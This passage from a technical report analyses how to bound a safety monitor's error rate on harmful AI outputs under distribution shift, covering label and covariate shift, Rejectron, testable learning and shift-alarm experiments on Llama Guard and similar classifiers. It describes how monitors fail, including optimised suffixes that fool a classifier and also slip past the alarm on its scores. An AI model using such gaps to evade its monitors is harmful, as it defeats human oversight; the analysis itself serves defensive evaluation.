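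The paper tests the method at 99% confidence on image classifiers, across 11 datasets with many kinds of shift. The table gives the share of cases in which the limit was at least the true error, and the average distance between the two. For comparison, the last row gives results for the estimation method from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*.

| Method | Held, ordinary training | Average gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Average gap |
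|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28 points | 100% | 19 points |
| Critic on output scores only | 98.9% | 15 points | 75% | 9 points |
| The same, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 8 points | 41.7% | 6 points |
| Thresholded confidence | 30% | 7 points | 18.3% | 8 points |

The failures under domain-adversarial training occur because that training removes the features a critic would use to separate source from target. The critic therefore fails whether or not the monitor is accurate.

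An average gap of 15 points is useful for deciding whether a classifier's error is nearer 20% or 60%, but not for supporting a claim that it is 2%. For the monitor, the sampling term alone is 2.7 points with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 95% confidence. Even if the critic found nothing, the developers would need about 75,000 inputs of each kind to bring the limit down to 2%.

Choosing the critic's features also means choosing H again. A critic that uses all the monitor's features can probably pick out the new language and disagree with the monitor there, which makes Δ about 5% and the limit again worse than the worst-case figure. In the example where outputs in the new language score like ordinary unflagged ones, a critic that uses only output scores cannot separate them. It would find a Δ of at most about 0.1 points, when the true value is almost 2.

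The assumption rests on a view about simplicity and a record of past cases. The paper argues that the true labelling rule is never the worst possible one, because nobody chooses the target distribution and the labels to defeat h. That is reasonable for photographs from a new camera, but the argument's main premise is false for a safety monitor, because attackers look for inputs on which h is wrong.

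The method's record is better than that of any rival in the table, but it comes from a sample of cases. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 90 cases with ordinary training. No failures in 90 independent cases would limit the failure rate to about 3%, but these cases share datasets and are all images. Applying the result to text monitors assumes that the next shift resembles the earlier ones. Developers also cannot check the method's own assumption separately for their case, because the paper shows that it is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. The paper proposes a score, based on how quickly the critic learns to agree with h on the source, that tends to fall when the critic has too few features. By the two-worlds argument, no such score can confirm the assumption from unlabelled data.

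### Removing the source error from the guarantee

The bound with λ is loose even when nothing shifts. If the best classifier in H errs on 1% of inputs and deployment is identical to the test, λ is 2%. The bound for that classifier is then 1% + 0 + 2% = 3%, which is three times its actual error rate and too high to prove the 2% claim.

Mohri avoids this by using separate reference classifiers for source and target. His bound is the sum of the disagreement between h and the source reference, half the discrepancy, the target error of the target reference, and a measure of how far apart the references are. When h is the best classifier in H and there is no shift, the bound gives the correct 1%. But two of its terms depend on target labels, and when h is the source reference, the bound doesn't include the measured source error.

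*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* removes one of the three shares by changing what the developers measure. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

SMAE(h) = max over f in H of [P(h ≠ f) − err_Q(f)].

Both parts are observable, one from unlabelled target inputs and the other from the labelled test. A small value means that h is no further from any classifier f on the target than the true labels are from f on the source. With g again the best joint classifier, two steps connect SMAE to the target error:

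err_P(h) ≤ err_P(g) + P(h ≠ g) ≤ err_P(g) + err_Q(g) + SMAE(h) = λ + SMAE(h).

SMAE(h) in turn is at most the ordinary multiaccuracy error, which is the same formula with Q in place of P, plus the largest disagreement discrepancy Δ(h, f) over all f in H. A known training procedure can bring the multiaccuracy error close to zero, which leaves a guarantee of λ plus the discrepancy, with no separate term for the best source error. When the inputs don't shift, the guarantee is twice the best error instead of three times.

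That training procedure produces a randomised classifier, and a classifier with a better guarantee can make more errors. Suppose H contains only "flag everything" and "flag nothing", and 10% of outputs are harmful in both testing and deployment, so λ is 20%. The rule "flag nothing" errs on 10% of outputs and is guaranteed to err on at most 30%. A classifier that flags 10% of outputs at random has a multiaccuracy error of 0 and is guaranteed to err on at most 20%, but it errs on 18%. Choosing the classifier with the better guarantee would therefore nearly double the error rate.

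Computing SMAE for an existing monitor requires no retraining, and SMAE is never looser than the classical bound that uses the same one-classifier discrepancy. It still depends on the choice of H. If H contains a classifier that is perfect on the source and contradicts the monitor throughout the new language, the two disagree on 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95% of deployment outputs. SMAE is then at least 5.95%, which is also the lowest limit that the two-worlds argument allows.

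The paper also warns against reweighting the source to lower the discrepancy, because this can raise λ without limit. In the second of the two reweighting examples from 2010, λ rises from 0.1 to nearly 1.

### What an argument for a small λ would contain

A safety argument that relies on λ has to name the class H and the features before anyone measures the discrepancy d, and use the same class and features for both d and λ. Otherwise the developers can measure d with a small class and argue that λ is small using a large one.

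The assumption also needs a numerical bound on λ. For the 2% claim, λ must be below 0.8% even if d is zero, so H must contain a classifier that errs on fewer than 0.8% of test outputs. The deployed monitor errs on about 1%. The developers would therefore have to produce a classifier that errs less often on test outputs than the monitor does, which they can check with the labelled test set.

The target half of the combined error needs new evidence. Experience with multilingual classifiers such as CREST makes it plausible that one network can judge harm in many languages, but it doesn't establish that the combined error is below 0.8%, as the argument requires. A labelled benchmark in the new language could provide that evidence if deployment outputs resemble it. But the developers could then measure the monitor's errors directly on the same benchmark, which would make λ unnecessary.

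Much of the difficulty comes from not specifying g. If another organisation has tested a classifier g in the new language, the developers can run g on their own unlabelled outputs and count how often the monitor disagrees with it. They then need only the first of the three inequalities, which doesn't involve d or λ. For example, if g errs on at most 10% of outputs in the new language and the monitor disagrees with g on at most 7%, the monitor errs on at most 17%. This is just under the 17.5% that the 2% claim allows, but it doesn't account for the chance that either limit fails. An assumption about a specific g is easier to defend than one about the best member of a class, because a reviewer can ask who tested g, on what outputs, and how many.

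The remaining assumption is that g's error rate on its own benchmark holds for the outputs the monitor checks. The share of harmful outputs may well differ between the benchmark and deployment, so the developers need a reason to think that harmful outputs in that language look the same in both settings, and that harmless outputs do too.

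## Option three: assume part of the process that generates the data stays the same

Label shift is the assumption that harmful outputs look the same in the test set as in deployment, and that harmless outputs do too. Developers can make this assumption about their own test set without involving any outside classifier. The unlabelled deployment outputs then contain enough information to calculate the classifier's error rate in deployment.

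A distribution of inputs and labels consists of the class frequencies and the inputs within each class. Under label shift, the inputs within each class stay the same, so the labelled test shows what harmful and harmless outputs look like in deployment. The only missing number is the harmful share, which can be estimated from any observable quantity that changes with it. As under covariate shift with overlap, only one labelling rule then fits the data, so the error of every classifier is identifiable.

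### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's own verdicts as the observable quantity. Their method starts from the confusion matrix, which gives the share of test examples with each combination of verdict and true class. For the monitor that missed 40 of 200 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 60 of 9,800 harmless ones, it is:

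| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed | 0.4% | 97.4% |

Let w₁ be how many times more common harmful outputs are in deployment than in testing, and w₀ the same ratio for harmless outputs. If each class looks the same as before, the monitor treats it the same as before, so

share flagged in deployment = 1.6% × w₁ + 0.6% × w₀

share passed in deployment = 0.4% × w₁ + 97.4% × w₀.

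Suppose the monitor flags 8.55% of deployment outputs and passes 91.45%. The solution is w₁ = 5 and w₀ = 0.918, so the harmful share has risen from 2% to 10%. The same weights give the target error without any labelled deployment outputs: 0.4% × 5 + 0.6% × 0.918, or about 2.6%.

The method works only if the test includes every class that occurs in deployment and the confusion matrix is invertible. A monitor that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often doesn't meet the second condition, so its flags can't be used to estimate the share of outputs that are harmful. The monitor doesn't have to be accurate, but a better one gives a more precise estimate.

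A safety argument needs a limit on the error rate as well as an estimate of it. Lipton and colleagues' error bound contains an unspecified constant, and it applies only when the number of labelled examples n exceeds 80 ln(n)/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. Here σ is about 0.016, because so few test outputs are both harmful and flagged, so the bound starts to apply at about 4.8 million examples. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) gives more precise estimates from the same data, but its guarantees also describe what happens as the samples grow.

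With two classes, a simpler method is to compute exact binomial limits on the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share flagged in deployment, then take the combination within those limits that gives the highest target error. Each limit is set at 98.3% confidence so that the three together reach 95%. If the monitor flags 220 of 10,000 deployment outputs, as it did in testing, the upper limit on the target error is about 1.4%, so the 2% claim holds. The claim fails once the monitor flags roughly 4% of outputs.

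### Label shift and the missing language

Unlabelled data can refute label shift by giving a negative solution for w₁ or w₀ that sampling error can't explain. For the monitor, this happens only if it flags less than 0.6% or more than 80% of outputs. Comparing the share of scores in each range is a stricter check, because under label shift the distribution of scores in deployment must be a mixture of the test distributions for harmful and harmless outputs.

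Language gives the strictest check of label shift here. None of the 200 harmful test outputs was in the new language, so by the rule of 3/n the new language makes up less than 1.5% of harmful outputs. The bound for harmless outputs is 0.03%. Under label shift, the new language could make up at most 1.5% of deployment outputs, even if every one of them were harmful. It makes up 5%, so the label shift assumption is false for this deployment.

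Developers who looked only at the monitor's verdicts and scores would not find this out. If the monitor that cannot process the new language scores every output in it like an ordinary harmless one, even though 40% of them are harmful, the deployment scores are an exact mixture of the two classes' test scores. Developers using the confusion-matrix method would estimate that the harmful share has fallen to 1.9% and that the error is 1%, when the true figures are 3.9% and 3%. Lipton and colleagues also propose a test that compares verdict frequencies in the two samples, but it assumes label shift and tests only whether the class frequencies have changed.

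*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that the distribution of inputs for each class stays the same within each group, while the mix of groups and classes may change freely. If the groups are languages, developers can solve the equations above separately for each language, but the estimates are less precise. Spread over ten languages, the 200 harmful outputs leave 20 in each, and 4 misses in 20 give a 95% upper limit of 40% on the miss rate. This method also doesn't help with the missing language, which has no confusion matrix.

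### The same data under two assumptions

The choice between covariate shift and label shift can matter more than any amount of data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* gives an example in which each input is a single number. For one choice of its parameters, half the source inputs belong to class 0 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1, and the other half belong to class 1 and follow one with mean +1. Both distributions have variance 1. The target inputs come from the same two distributions, but 90% come from the one with mean −1. Suppose the developers know all this exactly.

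Under label shift, class 0 makes up 90% of the target. Under covariate shift, each input has the same label probabilities as in the source. At x = 0.5, for example, the probability of class 1 was 73% in the source. It stays at 73% under covariate shift but falls to 23% under label shift, because class 1 is now much rarer.

A classifier that assigns class 1 to every input above a threshold of 1 misclassifies 2.3% of class 0 and 50% of class 1 under label shift, so its error rate is 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%. Under covariate shift its error rate is about 22%, because many inputs below 1 belong to class 1. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

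| Threshold | Error under label shift | Error under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| None (always class 1) | 90% | 72% |
| −1 | 45% | 31% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 7% | 22% |
| None (always class 0) | 10% | 28% |

The paper claims that the two errors differ for every classifier, but its proof contains a sign error. Covariate shift gives the lower error at one end of the table and the higher error at the other. The difference changes continuously with the threshold, so it must be zero somewhere, and with these numbers it is zero at threshold 0. The conclusion still holds, because one classifier with two possible errors is enough to show that no method can be right under both assumptions. If covariate shift were true, a safety argument based on label shift would understate the error of the classifier with threshold 1 by a factor of three, and the mistake could not be detected from either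 kind of data.

### Which way the causes run

The data cannot show which assumption holds, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of how inputs and labels arise. Lipton and colleagues, following Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), associate label shift with cases in which the label causes the input, and covariate shift with cases in which the input causes the label. The reasoning is that a mechanism that turns causes into effects can stay the same while the causes become more or less common. In the epidemic example, the disease still causes the same symptoms, but a coughing patient is more likely to have the disease, which violates covariate shift.

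This is a reason to expect stability, but it does not guarantee it. A new X-ray machine can change how pneumonia looks on the images, and the label shift assumption then fails even though the disease still causes the symptoms. Some inputs also mix causes and effects. Cheng and colleagues describe a patient record that contains age and sex as well as symptoms. Disease does not cause age, and symptoms do not cause disease, so neither standard assumption fits. Their group-label shift assumption treats age and sex as the groups and the symptoms as effects.

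For the monitor, people decide whether an output is harmful by reading it, so the text determines the label. This supports assuming covariate shift on the full text, provided that the developer and the deployer apply the same policy. If the text determines the label completely, label shift is a special case of covariate shift where the density ratio is the same for all harmful outputs and the same for all harmless ones. The two assumptions then imply the same label for every output, unlike in the bell curve example. Label shift also assumes that the topics, phrasings and languages of harmful outputs keep their proportions. This could be reasonable when the same product gains users of the same kinds and only the number of malicious ones grows. It is hard to justify if attackers change their methods once the monitor starts to catch them.

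### Assuming that the distribution has not moved far

Developers may not want to say which part of the process stays fixed, and may assume instead that the whole distribution stays within some distance of the source. The simplest such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The monitor is wrong" is such an event, so

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + TV(P, Q).

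With 1.18% for the first term, the 2% claim requires a total variation distance of at most 0.8 percentage points.

TV(P, Q) is the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, and unlabelled data can be used to estimate only the distance between the input distributions. The two distances are equal under covariate shift, but otherwise the joint distance can be much larger. If the deployer's policy differs from the developer's on 3% of outputs and the inputs have not changed, the input distance is 0 and the joint distance is 0.03.

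Even the assumption about inputs is easier to refute than to confirm. If a separate classifier correctly sorts a share a of an equal mix of test and deployment inputs, the distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50.5% on fresh data, if sampling error cannot explain it, therefore means a distance of at least 1 point, which rules out the radius that the 2% claim needs. As with overlap, failing to tell the two apart does not prove that the distance is small. For the monitor, the new language alone makes the distance about 5 points, which raises the limit on the error rate to 6.2%.

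Developers can justify a radius when they control the change. Suppose at most 0.5% of the monitor's traffic comes from a new product, and the developers know that the rest comes from the same distribution as the test. The total variation distance is then at most 0.5 points, whatever the new product's outputs look like, and the limit is 1.7%.

Two recent papers use a different distance, which measures how far on average one would have to move the inputs of one distribution to turn it into the other. It is called the Wasserstein distance. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, assume covariate shift, an upper limit ρ on this distance, and a known limit L on how fast the loss can change as the input moves. Their bound is

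target loss ≤ source loss + ρL.

The developers have to supply ρ, either as a design choice or as a confidence limit from another method. The loss must also vary smoothly with the classifier's output, and a plain count of errors does not.

However, the bound is false as stated, because the proof moves an input from one place to another without accounting for the change in its label probabilities. A monitor that never flags anything always gives the same answer, so L is 0, and the bound implies that its loss cannot rise under any covariate shift. But its loss is the share of outputs that are harmful, which can rise from 2% to 10% while every output keeps its correct label. Repairing the bound would require assuming a numerical limit on how much labels can differ between similar inputs. That assumption is doubtful for text, because changing one word can make a set of instructions dangerous.

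Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, include the missing term. They pair source inputs with nearby target inputs and add the average difference between the labels in each pair. The bound covers any combination of shifts, even without overlap, and for the monitor that never flags anything, the added term reflects the increase in harmful outputs. They call the bound estimable because it can be computed from samples, but those samples must include labelled target examples, which developers could use to count the monitor's errors directly.

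The statistical guarantee also holds only above a sample size that the theorem does not specify. Chen and Xia tested the bound on a contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes. They trained on one enzyme family and computed bounds for 179 others. The true errors were mostly just below the bounds. The method can therefore help explain a failure after the labels arrive, by showing how much of it came from changed inputs and how much from changed labels.

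### Predicting accuracy from confidence or agreement

Some methods predict accuracy from the classifier's behaviour on unlabelled inputs, without stating an assumption about what stays the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes one called average thresholded confidence. The developers choose a confidence level t so that the share of test examples below it equals the test error, which is 1% for the monitor. They then report the share of deployment outputs below t as the predicted error rate in deployment.

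On the test set, t is chosen so that the number of correct outputs below it equals the number of wrong outputs above it. The predicted accuracy is right in deployment if the two numbers are still equal there. The paper proves that they are in a small model, where a classifier relies partly on a genuine feature and partly on a misleading one, and only the misleading feature's rate of agreement with the label changes. The genuine feature's distribution within each class has to stay fixed. If its range shrinks, the method overestimates accuracy.

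In the paper's 2022 experiments, the predictions were off by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average for most of the image and text collections. The collection most relevant to a safety monitor is CivilComments, which contains online comments labelled for toxicity. Predictions for it were off by 7.1 points on average, above the range of 0.4 to 5.8 given in the paper's summary.

The results were worst for subtypes of a class absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of a familiar kind of animal. For these shifts, the average error of the best variant was between 6.6 and 18.3 points. A new language is a shift of this kind, and the 2% claim leaves a margin of 0.8 points.

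Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, found that thresholded confidence misestimated the error by 4.5 to 5.1 points on average on three collections of artificially corrupted images, and that it often underestimated the error when the corruption was severe. Their own method, which measures how far the classifier's output probabilities have moved from the source labels, was off by 1.8 to 2.9 points. But it assumes that the class frequencies stay fixed. If the share of harmful inputs rose from 2% to 10%, it would estimate an error of 8% for a monitor that made no mistakes.

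Other methods use agreement between models. The simplest trains a second model on the same task and uses the rate at which the two disagree as an estimate of the error. Lu and colleagues found that this always underestimated the error in their setting, by 15 to 34 points, probably because both models started from the same pretrained weights and so made similar mistakes. Many safety classifiers also start from a pretrained language model.

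Agreement on the line (Baek et al., 2022) estimates a model's accuracy after a shift without labels from the shifted data. Across many models, accuracy after a shift is often close to a straight-line function of accuracy before it, on a suitable scale, and the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows the same line. Developers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which require no labels, and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its test accuracy. The method depends on the two lines coinciding, which can only be checked with target labels. For example, if the inputs shift to a new language and every model passes all of them, the models agree completely and the method predicts high accuracy, even if many of those labels are wrong.

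One can also learn the relation between shift and accuracy from artificial examples. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made thousands of altered copies of a labelled set of handwritten digits, with new backgrounds, rotations and colours. They measured a classifier's accuracy on each copy and the copy's distance from the original. A straight line fitted to these results predicted 26% accuracy on one real collection of digits and 50% on another, while the true accuracies were 25% and 64%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* fitted a similar regression on familiar subtypes and tested it on unfamiliar ones, where its predictions were off by 13 percentage points on average.

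It is hard to think of causal knowledge that would justify these predictors for a monitor. Confidence and agreement are properties of the models, and nothing about how people write harmful text in a new language links them to the number of mistakes. But an experiment could refute the assumption. The developers can leave a language they have labels for out of both training and the test set, apply the predictor to it as if it were new, and compare the prediction with the actual error count. If the predictor misses by 3 points on Portuguese, nobody should trust it to within 0.8 points on the language that has no labels. Success on ten such languages would still only show that the predictor worked in past cases, as with the critic method.

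## Option four: let the method reject inputs or refuse to certify

The two-worlds argument assumes that the monitor judges every output in the new language. If a language detector sends those outputs elsewhere, the monitor makes no errors on them in either world. If the other 95% of outputs follow the test distribution, the monitor's errors amount to at most 0.95 × 1.18%, or about 1.1%, of all deployment outputs.

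This deals only with gaps the developers have noticed. Since 2020, researchers have designed methods that search for the gaps themselves. Their guarantees hold for any change in the inputs, even one an attacker chooses. Some of these methods reject single inputs, and others accept or refuse a whole deployment. They all need an assumption about labels. In the simplest version, the same rule labels the source and target inputs, and that rule belongs to a known class H of finite VC dimension. Assuming only covariate shift is not enough, because it allows labels to flip between neighbouring inputs.

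### Rejecting single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study methods that return a classifier h and a set S of inputs that h will classify. The method rejects everything outside S. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

The probability that an input x from the target is in S and h(x) is wrong, plus the probability that an input x from the source is not in S, is at most ε.

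This has to hold for every source, every target and every labelling rule in H. (They write P for the source and Q for the target, the reverse of the usage here, and call the model PQ learning.)

The second term counts rejected source inputs because, in general, no sound method can guarantee a limit on the share of target inputs it rejects. If the deployment inputs have nothing in common with the test inputs, the method may have to reject all of them. But the target rejection rate exceeds the source rejection rate by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions, and that distance is about 5 points for the monitor.

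Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs.

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the source examples.
2. Search H for a classifier c that agrees with h on every source example and disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, reject every input on which c and h disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

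Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Step 2 is much like the search for a critic in the disagreement-discrepancy method, but Rejectron removes the disputed inputs instead of adding them to the error limit.

The error guarantee holds because the true labelling rule is in H and agrees with h on every source example, so it is a candidate for c. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of the target inputs, the search would find a disagreement at least that large and the algorithm would not have stopped. The rejection rate is low because the algorithm never rejects a source example, and a region that contains none of n source examples probably has a small source probability, provided the region comes from a limited class.

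Suppose H consists of thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, and there are 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target inputs. With ε = 2%, the classifier errs on at most 2% of the target inputs in the batch. With 95% confidence, the algorithm also rejects at most about 14% of fresh inputs from the source. This holds even if an attacker who knows h and the source examples chooses the batch. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, keeping the source rejection rate to 10% takes about 42 million inputs of each kind. Guarantees about future target inputs are looser. Even for thresholds, the standard theorem needs about 1.2 million inputs of each kind to limit errors to 2% and source rejections to 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the square-root rate in general, because for some classes the sum of the two rates is at least a constant times √(d/n), where d is the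 VC dimension.

The monitor also breaks the assumption that some rule in H is perfect, unless H is richer than the class it came from. If the best common rule misclassifies up to a fraction η of both source and target inputs, no method can guarantee that the target error and the source rejection rate are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this limit is 3.5%. The developers can still accept more rejections to get fewer errors, or the reverse.

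Rejection without unlabelled target inputs would be much weaker, because an attacker who finds one input that h misclassifies can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained on eight lower-case letters, then built a batch in which half the images were copies of misclassified ones, each with one pixel changed slightly. An existing rejection method that did not use the batch failed on the copies. A simple version of their method, which trains a classifier to tell training images from the batch, had low error and rejection rates at a suitable cut-off. The existing method had an error rate of 0.8% on a batch that mixed in capital letters, but it rejected 21% of ordinary lower-case letters.

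### Accepting or refusing a whole deployment

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the method make one decision about the whole deployment. It sees labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either refuses or accepts and returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
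- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

This version assumes a rule in H that is perfect on both distributions. Without one, the standard guarantee on acceptance becomes

target error ≤ λ + (lowest source error in H) + ε,

where λ is the joint error from Option two. Like the bound there, this guarantee comes to three times the lowest error in H (plus ε) when nothing shifts. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* removes the middle term by making a small shift multiaccuracy error the condition for soundness.

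No method can remove λ. Suppose the deployment inputs have exactly the test distribution, so that the method must accept, and the developer's policy is in H. If the deployer applies the same policy, λ is 0 and the classifier may err on at most ε of inputs. If the deployer's policy differs on 3% of outputs, λ is 3%, and the same classifier errs on at least 3% − ε of inputs.

A typical method computes the average of every product of up to k features, called a moment, on the deployment inputs and refuses if any moment differs too much from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled examples and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment. The proof requires every rule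 in H to lie between two polynomials that are close together on average under the training distribution.

### What can be computed

Removing the assumptions about the target requires strong assumptions about the training inputs. Klivans and colleagues obtain the following running times, where d is the number of features and O and Ω hide unspecified constants.

| Rules in H | Training inputs | Running time |
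|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian) | Polynomial in d/ε, with an error limit of a constant times λ, plus ε |
| Any flat boundary, one rule perfect on source and target | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Any flat boundary, no perfect rule | Gaussian | About d^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform yes/no features | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
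| All monotone rules | Uniform yes/no features | At least 2^Ω(d) |

A monotone rule never changes its label from 1 to 0 when a feature changes from "no" to "yes". Without a shift, known algorithms learn such rules in about 2^√d time, so certifying after a possible shift can be much harder than learning. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) covers rules that combine k flat boundaries through the origin. Its method runs in time polynomial in d when k and ε are fixed. It assumes that the training inputs are Gaussian and that each class makes up at least a share ε of the examples.

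For a single flat boundary with no perfect rule, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* proves a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) under Gaussian inputs. The bound applies to the paper's own, stronger soundness condition and to algorithms that use the data only through averages, such as gradient descent and moment matching. The safety classifiers discussed below represent each text as d numbers, with d between 768 and 4,096. For d = 768 and ε = 10%, d^(1/ε) is about 7 × 10²⁸. The actual bound depends on the constant hidden by Ω, but a margin of 0.8 points would need an ε much smaller than 10%, which would raise the bound.

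*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to networks that predict a number, with squared loss instead of an error count. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further regularity condition. For a general class of deeper networks, it grows like 2 to the power k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε, up to constants and logarithms, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With 1,000 units, ten layers and ε = 10%, that exponent is about 160 million. The target labels also have to be bounded in some sense, and the paper includes a proof that this assumption is necessary.

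Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that dropping the assumption about training inputs makes the problem hard even for flat boundaries. They prove that, when the training distribution is arbitrary, an efficient method for accepting or refusing whole deployments can be turned into an efficient method for rejecting single inputs. The opposite conversion was already known. If the first method accepts, the new method rejects nothing. If it refuses, its refusal distinguishes the source sample from the target sample, which gives a weak test for where a single input came from. Repeating this on smaller and smaller regions divides the inputs into regions where the first method accepts, regions that hold almost only source inputs and regions that hold almost only target inputs. The new method rejects inputs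 in the last kind of region.

Because the two models are equivalent, known hardness results for one apply to the other. An efficient method for flat boundaries would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF formulas (an "or" of several "and" conditions), even if no input lies near the boundary. The paper avoids this obstacle for a learner that can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target.

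These classes are very different from the classifiers in use. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, and nobody expects its inputs to be Gaussian. Developers could still run Rejectron with ordinary network training in place of step 2, but the guarantee requires the best classifier in H, which network training may not find. If training finds no c that disagrees with the monitor, one may still exist.

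### Shift alarms on deployed safety classifiers

Monitoring systems usually raise an alarm when they detect a change in the inputs or scores. Testing for every possible change takes too many samples to be practical. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) notes that checking whether 100 yes/no features are uniformly distributed takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, samples. The paper studies a weaker test that looks only for differences that a limited class of rules can detect. For a class of VC dimension D, this test needs on the order of D/ε² samples, but it can miss any shift that no rule in the class detects.

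Leong measured how such alarms behave on four safety classifiers, two of them fine-tuned text classifiers (Text-Moderation and a version of DeBERTa) and two built on language models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set from the start of the stream. It fires when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold calibrated on 50 streams without a shift. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful text inside long harmless documents, public jailbreak prompts, or prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier. The four classifiers, five kinds of prompt, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs.

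The alarm eventually fired in all 800 runs, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm fired before the shift began or also fired on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 40 prompts, and the slowest case, Llama Guard on Singlish, averaged 94. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5% across the classifiers. When harmless traffic for DeBERTa came from five sources instead of one, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

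In these tests, the alarm could respond to the change in classes without any loss of accuracy, because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful. In 200 of the 300 long documents, the set-up had cut off the harmful passage, and the alarm still fired on the harmless text around it. Every prompt after the onset was also of the new kind. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the alarm needed a share of at least 20% to detect 80% of cases.

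A language that makes up 5% of outputs can move the cumulative distribution of scores by at most 5 percentage points, while one of Leong's set-ups has an alarm threshold of 29 points. Another detector, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts in the simulation. But its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was about 7% in one run and close to 100% in the other.

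An attack that fools a classifier can also avoid triggering an alarm that monitors the classifier's scores. Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores resembled those of harmless prompts. The sample is small, but a monitor that scores the new language like ordinary text fails for the same reason.

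After an alarm, Leong's system switches to weighted conformal prediction (see Option one) with an estimated density ratio. It abstains when the prediction set contains both classes or neither. The target was 90% coverage, meaning the set should contain the true label for 90% of inputs. The table gives the coverage after the shift, without and with reweighting, calculated from the losses and recoveries Leong reports.

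| Classifier | Before shift | Jailbreak prompts | Paraphrases | Attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

Coverage fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and reweighting restored it to 90% in only one of them. For every classifier except DeBERTa, the model that estimates the density ratio separated calibration prompts from new prompts perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt the same minimum weight, so reweighting had almost no effect. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratio raised coverage on jailbreak prompts to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this fix on the other shifts.

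The experiment is not a fair test of the conformal theorem. All calibration prompts were harmless and all new ones counted as harmful, which violates the covariate shift assumption in the features, and the implementation simplifies the weights. It does show that a standard recipe can fail without warning. Leong also did not measure how often the system abstained, so it is unclear how much abstention the one success required.

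### What rejection costs a safety argument

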